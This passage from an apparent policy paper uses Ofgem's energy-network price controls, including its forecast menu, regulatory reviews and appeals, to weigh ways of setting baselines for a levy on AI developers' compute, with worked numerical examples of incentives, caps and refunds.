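Reviews also involve bargaining. In July 2025, Ofgem's draft decisions cut £3.1 billion from the upfront spending that electricity transmission companies had requested, £3.8 billion from the gas distribution networks' requests and £1.6 billion from National Gas's, according to Utility Week (2025). Ofgem said some of these cuts were for projects it might accept once the companies had clarified them. The consultancy Oxera (2025) reports that by December Ofgem had allowed 85 percent of the requested baseline spending, up from 74 percent in the draft and close to the 84 percent of the previous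 round. The increase may reflect better evidence, successful pressure or both. If AI developers expected to be allowed 85 percent of what they requested, one that wanted a baseline of 200 units would ask for about 235.

Energy networks are also far easier to forecast than AI developers. Oxera notes that Ofgem assumed companies could become 1 percent more efficient each year, while the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had provisionally chosen 0.7 percent in a dispute over water prices. After five years, the costs projected under these two assumptions differ by about 1.5 percent. For an AI developer, annual growth of 2 times and 2.5 times are both plausible, and after five years the projections differ by a factor of three.

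### Paying for honest forecasts

In an earlier round of price controls, Ofgem tried to make it profitable for companies to forecast their spending honestly. Its Information Quality Incentive offered a menu of terms, and each company's forecast determined which it got. The CMA's *British Gas Trading Limited*, which concerns companies that run local electricity grids, gives the numbers.

Ofgem first estimated a company's efficient spending, which the menu scales to 100. The company's spending allowance was 75 percent of Ofgem's estimate plus 25 percent of the company's own forecast. The forecast also determined an upfront payment and a sharing rate, which is the part of any saving that the company keeps and the part of any overspending that it bears:

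gain = upfront payment + sharing rate × (allowance − actual spending)

Suppose a company privately expects to spend £100 million, and Ofgem estimates the same. If the company forecasts £100 million, its allowance is £100 million, so it has no saving to share, but it receives £1.7 million upfront. If it forecasts £120 million, its allowance rises to £105 million. It keeps half of the £5 million difference, or £2.5 million, but pays an upfront penalty of £1.8 million, which leaves it with £0.7 million. Without the upfront payment or penalty, it would do best by exaggerating as much as it could.

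The table shows the company's gain or loss, in millions of pounds, for three forecasts and three levels of actual spending.

| Actual spending | Forecast of 100 | Forecast of 110 | Forecast of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +1.7 | +1.5 | +0.7 |
| 110 | −4.3 | −4.1 | −4.3 |
| 120 | −10.3 | −9.6 | −9.3 |

In every row, the company does best if its forecast matches what it spends. A high forecast acts like insurance. The company pays upfront and in return bears 50 percent of any overspending instead of 60, which is worthwhile only if it really expects high costs.

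The menu would also work as a levy, with units of compute in place of spending. A developer that expects to use 120 units would owe $9.30 if it forecast 120 and $10.30 if it forecast 100. But the sharing rate would then be the levy on each additional unit, and it has to fall as the forecast rises, because the lower rate gives a fast-growing developer a reason to forecast accurately. A corrective levy designed this way would therefore give the developers that expand most the weakest incentive to limit their compute.

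The forecast also covers what a developer will do with the levy in force, not what it would do without one. The menu still depends on the authority's own estimate. Ofgem could compare 14 local grid companies, and its menu covered forecasts from 90 to 130 percent of its estimate. If the authority expected an AI developer to double in size each year and it grew 2.5-fold each year instead, an honest forecast for two years ahead would be 156 percent of the estimate, above the range of Ofgem's menu.

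### How the menu performed

Companies gained little by forecasting honestly. In the table, a company that expects to spend £100 million loses only £0.2 million by forecasting £110 million. Ofgem's *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions* (2018), slides for an industry workshop, gives a starker example from gas distribution. A company that forecast £105 million and spent £85 million would earn only £0.3 million less than if it had forecast accurately.

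All five groups of grid companies that went through the menu in 2014 forecast higher spending than Ofgem had estimated, by 3.8 to 13.4 percent. UK Power Networks, which exceeded Ofgem's estimate by the largest percentage, stood to lose about £345 million if it spent what it had forecast and to gain about £75 million if it spent what Ofgem thought necessary. The forecasts may have been honest, since Ofgem had based its estimate on the more efficient companies and then lowered it further.

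By 2018, more than halfway through the price controls, Ofgem could see that companies in three of the sectors had systematically forecast more spending than they now expected, by as much as 23 percent in one group. Ofgem thought that some of the difference might reflect real efficiency and some might reflect inflated forecasts, but it had no way to separate them. A tax office would face the same problem when a developer came in below its forecast.

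Ofgem considered a version of the menu with stronger penalties, under which the exaggeration in its gas example would have cost £2 million. It dropped the menu for the next round and now grades companies' business plans instead. Oxera reports that in 2025 six of eight companies earned a reward, and that no reward or penalty exceeded 0.118 percentage points of return on equity.

Penalizing developers whose forecasts keep missing in the same direction would require many forecasts. The Smith Institute examined such an incentive, which Ofgem had designed for National Grid's forecasts at 10 to 12 set points in the day. The penalty applied if at least 70 percent of a month's forecasts for any one point were too high, or at least 70 percent were too low. An unbiased forecaster would have paid the maximum penalty about four months a year by chance, and Ofgem changed the rule. An AI developer that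 reported quarterly would have a one-in-eight chance of missing in the same direction all year, even if its forecasts were unbiased.

### Presumptions that a developer can rebut

An authority can also assume a figure and leave the developer to prove it wrong. A presumptive commons-rent tax would apply this approach to the public data, such as Wikipedia and open-source code, on which developers train their models. The authority would presume that a set share of the profit from a powerful AI system comes from that data. If the share is 50 percent and the system earns $10 billion in rent, the developer starts with $5 billion of taxable rent. The developer could cut this to $2.5 billion by showing that half of the data behind the system's abilities was licensed. Developers of more capable systems would have to produce more evidence.

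Irwin and colleagues apply the same logic in proposing norm-based rates for token taxes. An independent commission would estimate how many tokens each type of model uses in an average run, and the tax authority would use that average to tax any developer that reported suspiciously few. Irwin and colleagues suggest updating the averages with usage data from AI companies such as Anthropic, so the commission would depend on taxpayers' data to set its norms. They concede that the commission and audits would be expensive, but expect the expense to be small compared with the revenue that governments could lose to automation.

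Setting the presumption at the average loses revenue if developers can rebut it. Suppose five developers use 300, 400, 500, 600 and 700 tokens for the same task, and the presumption is 500. The two lowest users prove their actual use, the others accept the presumption, and the authority taxes 2,200 tokens instead of 2,500. With a presumption of 700, the four lower users all have a reason to prove their actual use, and if they do, the authority taxes the full 2,500. But a high presumption overcharges any developer that uses less and cannot afford to prove it.

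A presumption also lets a company pay to keep its evidence from the auditors. At $10 million a point, Anthropic would owe $190 million under the highest of METR's variants and $137 million under the central estimate. If the authority presumed the highest figure, Anthropic could withhold its evidence by paying the extra $53 million.

This approach works for facts that leave records, such as licenses and token counts, but it works badly for a counterfactual baseline because a developer's main evidence would be its own plans.

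### Errors, lobbying and appeals

| Arrangement | Predictability | Main source of error | Target of lobbying | Likely legal disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path in the statute | High until Congress amends it | Growth departs from the path | Congress, at enactment and each amendment | What counts as a unit |
| Periodic review | High between reviews, low beyond the next one | Inflated requests and activity timed for the review | The agency, at every review | Each new decision |
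| Menu of forecasts | High once the developer has chosen its terms | The authority's own estimate, and a weak reward for honesty | The menu's rates and upfront payments | Changes made after forecasts are in |
| Rebuttable presumption | The highest possible bill is known in advance | Developers that cannot afford proof, or that gain by staying silent | The presumed figure | The evidence in each case |

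A baseline can survive a legal challenge even if it rests on a short record. In the 2015 case, the energy supplier British Gas objected to Ofgem's targets for customer satisfaction, for which only two years of data existed. Ofgem had borrowed a benchmark from other British service industries. The CMA considered it credible and dismissed that part of the appeal, partly because so little other evidence was available. Finding a benchmark for an AI levy would be even harder, because no other industry resembles frontier AI development closely enough.

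### Promising not to revise

A firm promise not to revise a baseline protects incentives by removing the ratchet effect. But it also prevents correction of any mistakes in the baseline, and forecasting errors grow every year.

The table shows the conflict for a levy of $1 a unit and a discount rate of 10 percent. The middle column gives the effective rate on a unit added just after a review, assuming that each review raises the next baseline by one unit for every lasting unit the developer has added. The last column assumes that the baseline starts at the developer's actual level and doubles each year, while the developer grows 2.5-fold.

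| Years between reviews | Effective rate on a lasting extra unit | Share of activity above the baseline just before the next review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 20% |
| 2 | 17% | 36% |
| 5 | 38% | 67% |
| 8 | 53% | 83% |

Ofgem's menu applied to eight-year price controls. Revising a levy's baseline every eight years would preserve about half of the levy's incentive, but by the end of that period a baseline meant to exempt ordinary growth would exempt a sixth of the developer's activity.

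Ofgem also found it hard to keep to its own rules. In 2013 it announced that a company would earn only its cost of capital if its forecast matched Ofgem's estimate and it then spent that amount. After the companies had submitted their forecasts, Ofgem lowered its estimates, partly to reflect savings from smart grids. No company would then have earned a reward, so Ofgem moved the break-even point from 100 to 102.9 percent of its estimate. The change cost consumers about £290 million, and British Gas appealed.

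British Gas argued that the change could not improve forecasts already submitted, and would teach companies to expect lenient treatment next time. Ofgem replied that companies would have less reason to forecast well if Ofgem could wipe out their rewards by changing its estimates afterwards. It added that the lower estimates had saved consumers far more than £290 million. British Gas answered that consumers would have had those savings anyway. British Gas was right that the change came too late to affect the current forecasts, but both sides were guessing at what companies would conclude for future rounds. Ofgem could have avoided the dispute by announcing in advance how the break-even point would move if its estimates changed.

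A legislature could do the same by promising a rule for revisions instead of a fixed path. For example, the authority might reopen the baseline only if the industry's total compute at the end of a year was more than 30 percent above or below the forecast. Developers would know what triggers a revision, and only large ones, such as a developer with a third of the industry's compute, could do much to influence whether one happens.

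Ofgem's 2018 workshop also set out when a regulator should not rely on allowances fixed in advance: when the past is a poor guide to the future, when costs are outside a company's control, and when the regulator cannot verify costs independently. The first and third conditions describe AI development well, which suggests that a levy with a fixed path would need some protection against errors in that path.

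### Bands, caps and refunds

A fixed band of exempt activity above the baseline, like the EU's 20 percent margin, soon becomes too narrow if the baseline underestimates ordinary growth. If the baseline doubles each year but ordinary activity grows 2.2-fold, that activity exceeds the baseline by 10 percent after one year, 21 percent after two, 33 percent after three and 46 percent after four. The band would have to widen every year to keep ordinary activity exempt.

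If a cap limited the bill in the worked example to 25 cents per unit of the developer's total activity, the developer would owe at most $156 for the 625 units it runs in year three. Without the cap, the bill would be $301 if the trend grew 1.8-fold, $225 if it doubled and $141 if it grew 2.2-fold. The cap would narrow the range from $141–$301 to $141–$156. But once the developer reached the cap, one more unit would cost it 25 cents instead of $1.

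Ofgem also considered lowering its sharing rate where it trusted its own estimates least. In its example, the sharing rate is 50 percent on the 600 of a company's costs that Ofgem can estimate independently and zero on the other 400, so the blended rate is 30 percent. By the same method, a tax authority that could forecast only the 60 percent of a developer's compute that serves existing customers might charge 60 cents a unit instead of $1. Research compute is the hardest part to forecast, so the developers doing the most research would pay the lowest rate. That would suit a levy meant to share profits but not one meant to slow dangerous research.

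Refunds correct errors in the forecast baseline. The authority bills the developer on the forecast and recalculates once the industry's figures are available. If the law set the year-three baseline at 400 units and the industry's growth later implied 484, the developer would get back $84 of the $225 it had paid. But if the levy had slowed the whole industry, the recalculated baseline would be too low and the refund too small.

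A rule that allows refunds but no extra charges favors developers. Suppose a developer has 625 units and owes $1 for each unit above the baseline. The correct baseline is 400, so it should pay $225, but the authority is equally likely to set the baseline at 324 or 484. At 324, the authority collects $301 and later refunds $76. At 484, it collects $141 and cannot recover the missing $84, so on average it collects $42 too little. Charging the difference later would remove the bias, but a developer short of cash might already have spent the money on its next training run. The authority could require a deposit, but that would tie up the developer's money until the baseline was settled.
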